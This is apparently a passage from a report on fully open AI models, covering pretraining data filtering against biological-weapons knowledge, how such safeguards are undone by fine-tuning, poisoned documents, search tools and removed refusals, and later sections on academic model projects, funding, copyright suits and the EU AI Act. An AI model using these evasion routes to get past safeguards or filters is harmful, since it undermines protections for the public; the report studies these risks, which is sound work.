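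O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects other than biology did not fall.

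### How well the ignorance lasted

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often far fewer. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They also still lacked this material after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which was enough to undo a leading safeguard of the older kind. This matters because honest companies can disable a safeguard by accident when they adapt a model to their own work.

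O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their longest runs took about 17 hours on two chips, and a person who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands more. They think the main obstacle would be the text to train on. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of really dangerous material would need rarer expertise. Nobody knows how good such a collection would have to be.

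The approach failed in several ways:

- A filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in front of the model, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard reduced this, but no combination withstood every attack in the study. O'Brien and colleagues add that in such cases the model may contribute little, because the person could have read the search results directly.
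- Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from the training data, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke. A model needs particular facts to explain a laboratory technique, but hardly any to be abusive.
- Teaching the model false biology, as an extra precaution, did not help. It often made the filtered models better at the test.

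The models were also small and weaker than others of their size, so the study doesn't show what filtering would do to a leading model.

### What later studies found

Researchers at EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, have tried to go beyond filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge while a model was learning everything else. With a 1-billion-parameter model, they needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression can also harm what the model is supposed to keep, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

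Filtering also works in some specialised models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, and that developers typically release with open weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse on those proteins without harming their performance on others. Larger models tended to lose more of the unwanted ability, which is encouraging because they are the ones people worry about.

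The most serious challenge came in October, when *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined EleutherAI's own models, one filtered and one not. Different sets of numbers inside a model can produce the same behaviour, and some sets respond more slowly to further training. By switching the unfiltered model to such a set, the researchers used little compute to give it the same apparent resistance as the filtered one, without removing anything from its training data. They concluded that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for this effect.

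If they are right, a model that is slow to relearn something in a test may not be slow for an attacker who uses a different method. The result doesn't affect the original finding that filtered models know less when they are released, but it does mean that developers shouldn't present a figure such as 10,000 steps as a measure of safety. DETER's result also measures how much fine-tuning it takes to restore knowledge, so it needs the same check.

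Outsiders could make this challenge only because EleutherAI had published both models and explained what it did. Several leading companies also say they filter dangerous text from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or whether the filtering worked.

### What open data and recipes add

Most training text was already on the web, so publishing it gives an attacker convenience more than access. The important exception is text that somebody has sorted. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld the documents they had removed, because a ready-made collection would have saved an attacker the work of finding them. LAION hid its deleted links for the same reason. A developer that filters for safety therefore has a good reason to withhold the text it removes, but it could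 still describe that text and let a few approved auditors examine it.

Zingg and colleagues point out that open data can also show attackers where a model's safety training is thin. Attackers can find the same gaps in a closed model by trial and error, so the data saves them time. Honest researchers can use the same data to find the gaps and ask the developer to fill them.

A published filter is easier to evade. Zingg and colleagues report that attackers who know how a filter works can write poisoned documents that get past it, which worries them especially because filtering is one of the few safeguards that survive the release of the weights. But this evidence is about people who deliberately plant text in training data. The scientists who wrote the biology papers that EleutherAI wanted to remove had no reason to hide anything from a filter. Publishing a filter therefore weakens it against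 saboteurs but probably not against ordinary scientific text. A developer could publish the general method and keep the exact word list and thresholds private, though outsiders would then be less able to check for mistakes.

A complete recipe for a large model helps only those who can afford to follow it. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. An organisation that can spend that much on computing can usually hire people who know how to train a model, so the recipe saves it time and helps it avoid mistakes. A lone attacker gains almost nothing from the recipe and can download finished weights instead.

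Some parts of a recipe deserve more caution. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 good at finding flaws by having it practice on suitable exercises. If a developer published a full set of these exercises, other people could use them to teach hacking skills to models that lack them, within the limits set by each model's initial training. Defenders could use the exercises too. A developer can publish other parts of its recipe, such as its code for removing duplicate web pages, without publishing exercises in breaking into browsers.

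### What an easy training tool adds

A platform such as Oumi makes fine-tuning easier for everyone, including people who want to remove a model's refusals. The marginal risk depends on what those people would use otherwise. NVIDIA and EleutherAI both publish free training software. Oumi's ready-made recipes save an inexperienced user some frustrating days, but a determined attacker would remove the refusals without them.

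Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to train anything, because one skilled person can remove the refusals and share the result for everyone else to download. This happened with the image generators that Kapoor and colleagues studied. Making training easier increases the number of people who could remove refusals, but plenty of people already can.

Software is not what holds people back on harder projects. O'Brien and colleagues expected an attacker who wanted to restore dangerous knowledge to a model to struggle with the data, and Oumi's recipes don't supply dangerous data. However, if a future model could write good examples of dangerous material, the platform's tools for generating training data would make that data easier to produce. The risk would come mainly from the model that wrote the examples, because an attacker could connect the two models with little programming.

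Oumi's paid platform has an automated agent that does much of the skilled work, so it helps an unskilled person more than a free library does. But the work runs on Oumi's servers, where the company can see what customers ask for and close accounts. The free software is harder to use, but nobody can supervise its use. If Oumi added the agent to the free package, people could get the agent's help without supervision, and the risk of misuse would be worth reassessing.

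This argument is based on how the tools work, and a measurement would be better evidence. Researchers could give the same harmless fine-tuning task to two groups of beginners, one using Oumi and the other using older free tools, and compare how many in each group succeed.

### Published verifiers and guardrails

Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that attacks succeed more often when the attacker has access to a model's guardrails. An attacker with a private copy can also practise as often as they like, without the risk that an owner will notice and close their account.

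The usual reply is that secrecy is a weak defence. Attackers can study a hidden guardrail by sending it requests, and Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on models whose inner workings are secret already succeed at a high rate in many cases. Secrecy also keeps out honest testers, who have less time and money than attackers to get around it. Much of what developers know about the weaknesses of language models came from research on open-weight models, and they have used it to protect closed ones.

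In Anthropic's tests, the simple techniques that defeated the open model GLM-5.3 failed against Claude, but the tests don't show that Claude's guardrails held because they were secret. Anthropic may have built better ones, and it runs them on its own servers, where users can't switch them off. Users can't switch off an open guardrail in front of a closed model either. If a forum uses gpt-oss-safeguard to screen posts and someone finds a way past it, the forum's owner can change the written policy the same day. The attacker then faces the new policy, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can keep running the old version.

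For a verifier like HallOumi, misuse would mean rewording a false summary until the verifier accepts it. A dishonest writer could also do this with a closed verifier that paying customers can use. Readers can check the summary against the source document, which the writer can't change, so HallOumi's citations of the relevant lines protect them more than keeping its weights secret would. Someone who publishes an important summary can also check it with a second verifier trained on different data, since wording that gets past one may not get past the other.

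## What universities contribute, and who bears the costs

Outsiders could search OLMo 3's data and re-examine EleutherAI's filtered models because non-profit groups paid to train those models and gave away the results. James Landay thinks universities should do more of this work. According to Stanford HAI, he argues that they can commit to a project for longer than a product cycle, publish work for others to check, and study questions with no clear path to revenue. He wants them to build leading systems themselves instead of experimenting on small substitutes or through a company's paid service.

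Landay runs a university institute, so he is also arguing for institutions like his own. His argument is still plausible, and several projects have begun to test it.

### Four ways to organise the work

Oumi is a company that works with academics, while Apertus belongs to public institutions. The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists a core team of 23 people, all at ETH Zurich or EPFL.

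Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) is an American project to build fully open models for scientists. Ai2 leads it, with researchers at four universities. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million.

Marin began at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Its staff call it an "open lab" because they publish their code, data and experiments, including failed ones, as they work. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin joined Open Athena, a non-profit, in 2025 and has since grown from one full-time employee to ten.

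| Project | Whose computers | Who decides | What it publishes | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Each user's own or rented machines | The company | Free software, and the weights and data of some models | Until investors' money runs out, unless sales cover the costs |
| Apertus | Alps, the supercomputer at CSCS | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | Weights, data, code, checkpoints and the principles meant to guide the models | As long as Swiss public institutions support it |
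| OMAI | A cluster near Austin, Texas, with chips from NVIDIA | Ai2, under an agreement with NSF | Weights, data, code and checkpoints | Until July 2030 |
| Marin | Google's and CoreWeave's machines, plus donated computing | Marin's staff at Open Athena | Weights, data, code and a running record of experiments | As long as donors support it |

### What Oumi's partnership consists of

When Oumi launched, it described its partners as "researchers at" 13 universities: ten in the United States, Waterloo in Canada, and Cambridge and Oxford in Britain. It did not name the researchers or say that any university had joined as an institution, contributed money or gained a vote on the company's decisions. Professors often advise companies without committing their employers to anything, so SiliconANGLE's headline, "Startup backed by top universities", went too far.

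Oumi promised to coordinate joint research open to anyone. The clearest result in its software log is a NeurIPS competition, announced in June 2025, on choosing training data for vision-language models, which handle images as well as text. A data competition suits academics because a good entry depends more on careful selection than on owning thousands of chips. Oumi also has a web page where people can join its open research projects.

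Neither the launch announcement nor the log mentions a university lending computers to Oumi. The log lists Lambda, a cloud company, as the computing partner. Oumi asks researchers who use its software to credit the "Oumi Community" as the author, which is generous to volunteers but doesn't show who did what.

The partnership looks like a loose network of academics around a company. It costs the universities very little and obliges them to do very little. No university has publicly promised to maintain the free package if Oumi stopped doing so to concentrate on its paid platform, although the licence would allow any of them to.

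### Work meant to be checked

Marin provides the best evidence for Landay's claim that academics publish work for others to check. Before a large training run, the team announces how well it expects the model to predict text. Hall reports that the result for a model with 129 billion parameters came within 1% of the team's prediction. A laboratory that announces only its successes cannot earn this kind of credit, because nobody would know how many of its predictions had failed.

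The team did the same for its largest model, Marin 535B, which has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pretraining on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens, and explains the reasoning and experiments behind each part of the design. Other developers can therefore learn why the team made its choices, which they couldn't learn from the code alone.

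Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) gives an economic reason for publishing experiments. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. At that rate, a $10 million project would spend $8.2 million on experiments. If the developer keeps the results private, the next laboratory may have to pay for many of the same experiments again. The estimate is Ai2's own, and it doesn't show how much other laboratories save by reading Ai2's records.

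Universities also supply people who use the models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo's post-training, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that many graduate students told him they were building on OLMo when he visited a leading university. He thinks of Ai2's best work as research infrastructure, because outsiders can ask far more questions about a model than its makers have time for.

OMAI pays some academics to bring in such users. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Researcher Joins $152M Project to Advance AI for Scientific Research* describes the role of Samuel Carton, a computer scientist who will manage a community of scientists and use their feedback to improve how people work with the models. His university gets just over $500,000, about a third of one percent of the total, part of which pays for his own research on new materials. OMAI is mainly an investment in a non-profit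 laboratory that serves universities, not in the universities themselves.

The claim about long horizons is harder to assess. OMAI's award runs for five years, from August 2025 to July 2030, which is longer than most companies keep a model on sale. By June 2026, NSF had formally committed $18.1 million of its $75 million, according to a copy of the award record, NSF's *Research Infrastructure*. That is a normal pace for the first year of five, but the rest still depends on later federal decisions.

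### How far the money goes

OMAI's budget is $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, a rate that would use up OMAI's entire budget in about eight days.

Ordinary university departments have much less computing power. Stanford's *From the lab* describes Marlowe, the university's AI supercomputer, which has 248 H100 chips for more than 190 research groups, or about 1.3 chips per group if shared equally.

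Marin 535B could not have come from a machine like that. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, puts the planned run at 2.7 × 10^24 arithmetic operations on 11 NVIDIA systems, each with 72 chips. If every chip in Marlowe managed 400 trillion operations a second, which would be good going, the same training would take:

2.7 × 10^24 ÷ (248 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 27 million seconds, or about ten months

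Every other research group would have to stop work in the meantime. Marin used 792 chips for about 80 days, or roughly 1.5 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour, that would cost about $6 million, before salaries, earlier experiments and post-training. That is a very large sum for a professor, though tiny for a leading AI company.

To avoid paying for the full training run twice, the team first trained four small models, from 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the computing the full run would need. These models showed an instability that might have ruined the large model, and the team corrected it before starting the full run.

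Careful planning has not closed the gap with companies. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) places Snowball, an earlier Marin model, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Lambert wrote in 2026 that fully open post-training recipes were as far behind as they had ever been and were falling further behind.

Computing explains only part of this. Feuer points out that free software for reinforcement learning is immature and that very little good training data for it is public. Other young laboratories buy private datasets from brokers and hire large teams to write their own software. A fully open project could buy the same data, but the seller would probably not let the project publish it.

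How much the gap matters depends on the research. Chang and colleagues learned a good deal about how models forget from experiments on models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. A university can afford more experiments of this kind. But Landay also wants academics to study new behaviour at the scale where it first appears, which requires either far more money or a model someone else has trained.

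### Depending on the companies that make the chips

NVIDIA is paying for slightly more than half of OMAI. Wells, writing for NVIDIA in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*, says the company's share includes the chips and the software to run them. Noah Smith, the Ai2 researcher who leads the project, told NVIDIA that "we can't build the models without compute".

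Marin has a similar benefactor. The computing for its largest run came from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Jensen Huang is chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Marin's earlier models relied on another chipmaker, Google. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) recounts that Marin trained its 8-billion-parameter model on Google's TPU chips through a Google programme for researchers.

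Both companies have a commercial reason to donate, since students who learn on a company's chips may ask for the same chips when they get jobs. This doesn't make the research wrong, and anyone who suspects that a donor influenced OLMo or Marin can examine the data and code. The more immediate danger is that a donor stops giving, in which case the published models would remain available but might have no successors.

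Marin has reduced this danger by learning to use whatever chips it can get. Marin's user guide, *Training on Cloud GPUs*, lists Google's TPUs alongside NVIDIA chips at two sites of the cloud company CoreWeave. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes how the project kept costs down by using interruptible TPU time, which Google can take back when it needs the machines. Using both kinds of chip took extra work. The software that Marin had used on TPUs lacked a mature way to spread a mixture-of-experts model across NVIDIA's chips, so a very small team had to write one.

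Apertus is better protected, because a public institution owns Alps, the supercomputer it uses. Alps also contains NVIDIA chips, but its owner can keep using them without the manufacturer's goodwill. The owner still has to persuade the Swiss public bodies that fund Alps, and the other scientists who want time on it, that training language models is a worthwhile use of the machine.

### Staff leaving, and what changed at Ai2

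In 2026 Ai2 lost many of the people who had made it the leading American developer of fully open models. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced his departure on 12 March. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether such work was the best use of charitable money.

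Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna all went to Microsoft. Hajishirzi had helped lead both OLMo and OMAI, and Krishna had led Ai2's work on models that handle images. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 employees, including the core of the OLMo team, in a Microsoft group that aims to build superintelligence.

The terms of Ai2's main funding were changing too. The institute's largest supporter is now a $3.1 billion foundation created under the instructions of Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who started Ai2. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the foundation was replacing its general annual funding with grants for particular proposals, and that they expected it to prefer practical uses of AI to building foundation models. The foundation said that it was still developing its broader strategy and that Ai2's mission had not changed.

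Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna planned to keep their professorships at the University of Washington. A university can therefore keep a researcher as a teacher while a company gets much of the research. Lambert, who also left Ai2 but plans to keep working on open models, doesn't blame people who take such jobs, and nearly took one himself. He thinks scientists can't easily get support for ambitious work in the public interest, so even those who would like to be professors feel pressure to go where the money is.

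OMAI's money will last until 2030, but one of its leaders left within its first year. This is strong evidence that academic and non-profit research isn't naturally long-term. Even with good records, an organisation can't easily replace a team that has built several models together.

Smith still leads OMAI, and Ai2 began using its new cluster in May, a step GeekWire described as the project's first big milestone. GeekWire noted in 2025 that the award had made Ai2 less dependent on Allen's estate. Without the award, the foundation's change of policy would have threatened OLMo far more.

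Ai2's newest releases are small. On 30 November it introduced Olmicro, five language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest OLMo 3 model. All five share a design and a training recipe, and Ai2 is publishing checkpoints from throughout their training, so researchers can compare how abilities develop in models of different sizes. Small models suit that purpose, and Ai2 had three other releases planned for the same week, so it is too early to conclude that the institute has given up on large ones.

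Some of the new money is for applied work. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Google is giving about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn one of its weather models into an open tool for projecting the climate over the next five to 50 years. Ai2 plans to release the training code. The project fits Ai2's ideals, but it won't produce another model like OLMo.

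### Why published data attracts lawsuits

Fully open developers also take on a legal risk that their rivals can partly avoid. Zingg and colleagues note that publishing data makes copyright and privacy claims easier to prove, and because the law on training is unsettled, a developer can't be sure which claims would succeed.

Meta's experience shows why companies have become cautious. Its paper on the first Llama model listed the sources of its training data, including a collection that contained pirated books. The writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta in 2023 and relied on that paper in their complaint. Meta won on the main copyright question in June 2025, largely because the writers had not produced good evidence that the model harmed the market for their books. By then, Meta had stopped publishing such a list for its newer models.

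Keeping training data secret does not fully protect a developer from lawsuits. Anthropic keeps its data private, but in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about ten times OMAI's whole budget, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic is large enough to survive a settlement that most university projects could not.

Research organisations may have better legal defences, at least in Europe. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION after finding one of his pictures in its dataset. A Hamburg court dismissed the case in September 2024 because German law allows copying for scientific research. But LAION had published only links. A university that publishes the full text of its training data is distributing the text as well as copying it, and the research exception protects distribution less than copying.

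Publishing links is safer but less useful. Zingg and colleagues note that the material behind a link can change or disappear, as can a dataset's licence. For example, the books portion of RedPajama, an open collection for training language models, is no longer available.

Developers can remove personal details and protected works from the training data, or train a model so that it is less likely to repeat its sources word for word. Zingg and colleagues consider these methods imperfect and doubt that anyone knows whether a court would find them sufficient. A model's users may also bear some of the risk, because they could lose access to it or face claims themselves. If a government adopts a fully open model, more people will probably examine the data, and some of them may sue.

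The fear of lawsuits also makes the models worse. High-quality private data improves performance, but its owners rarely let developers publish it. Some developers publish most, but not all, of their data, while others do without the private data and accept a weaker model.

### The European exemption for open-source models

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Their developers normally have to do the following:

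- keep technical documentation for regulators, and give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training
- appoint a representative in the EU, if they are based outside it

Developers of open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption doesn't apply if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which regulators presume when training took more than 10^25 operations.

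The academic models are below that limit. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens, needed roughly 7 × 10^24 operations. Marin 535B needed less than half as many.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. The licence must allow people to use, change and share the model, as Apache 2.0 does. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that permit only research or non-commercial use, and those that set conditions for companies with many users. Llama 3.1's licence does not qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for separate permission. A developer that charges for the model can also lose the exemption.

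A non-commercial licence like HallOumi's would therefore not qualify for the exemption. Oumi may not need it, since these duties apply to general-purpose models and HallOumi performs one narrow task.

The Act doesn't require developers to publish their training data to qualify for the exemption. A company that releases its weights under Apache 2.0 but keeps its data private gets the same exemption as the Swiss universities, which publish their data and take on the legal risk. The exemption encourages developers to release their weights but gives them no reason to publish their data.

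### How Apertus complies

Apertus shows how much work the remaining duties can involve. EU copyright law lets website owners reserve their rights with a machine-readable notice, which developers must respect. Xu and colleagues report that the Apertus team went further: when an owner had opted out, it also removed the site's pages from collections made before the objection. The team used only sources with permissive licences, removed personal information, and trained the model to avoid reciting text.

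The team published a training summary for Apertus 1.0 that follows the EU's template. For version 1.5, it also maintains a public list of every dataset it used, with the version and licence of each, and all of the datasets are available to download. A writer can therefore check whether Apertus trained on a particular book, whereas a summary would normally give only a general idea of the sources.

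All this means the project can't use some training data that its competitors may be using. The team has accepted that as part of building a public model under Swiss and European standards. Companies that want to avoid legal trouble may find the model attractive even if a rival model scores higher.

The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, but people must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the finished models from Hugging Face. Registration also lets the team tell them about updates. A regulator might ask whether the policy restricts use in a way that the licence doesn't. Apache 2.0 lets people pass the model on, so someone who gets a copy from another user may never have seen the policy.
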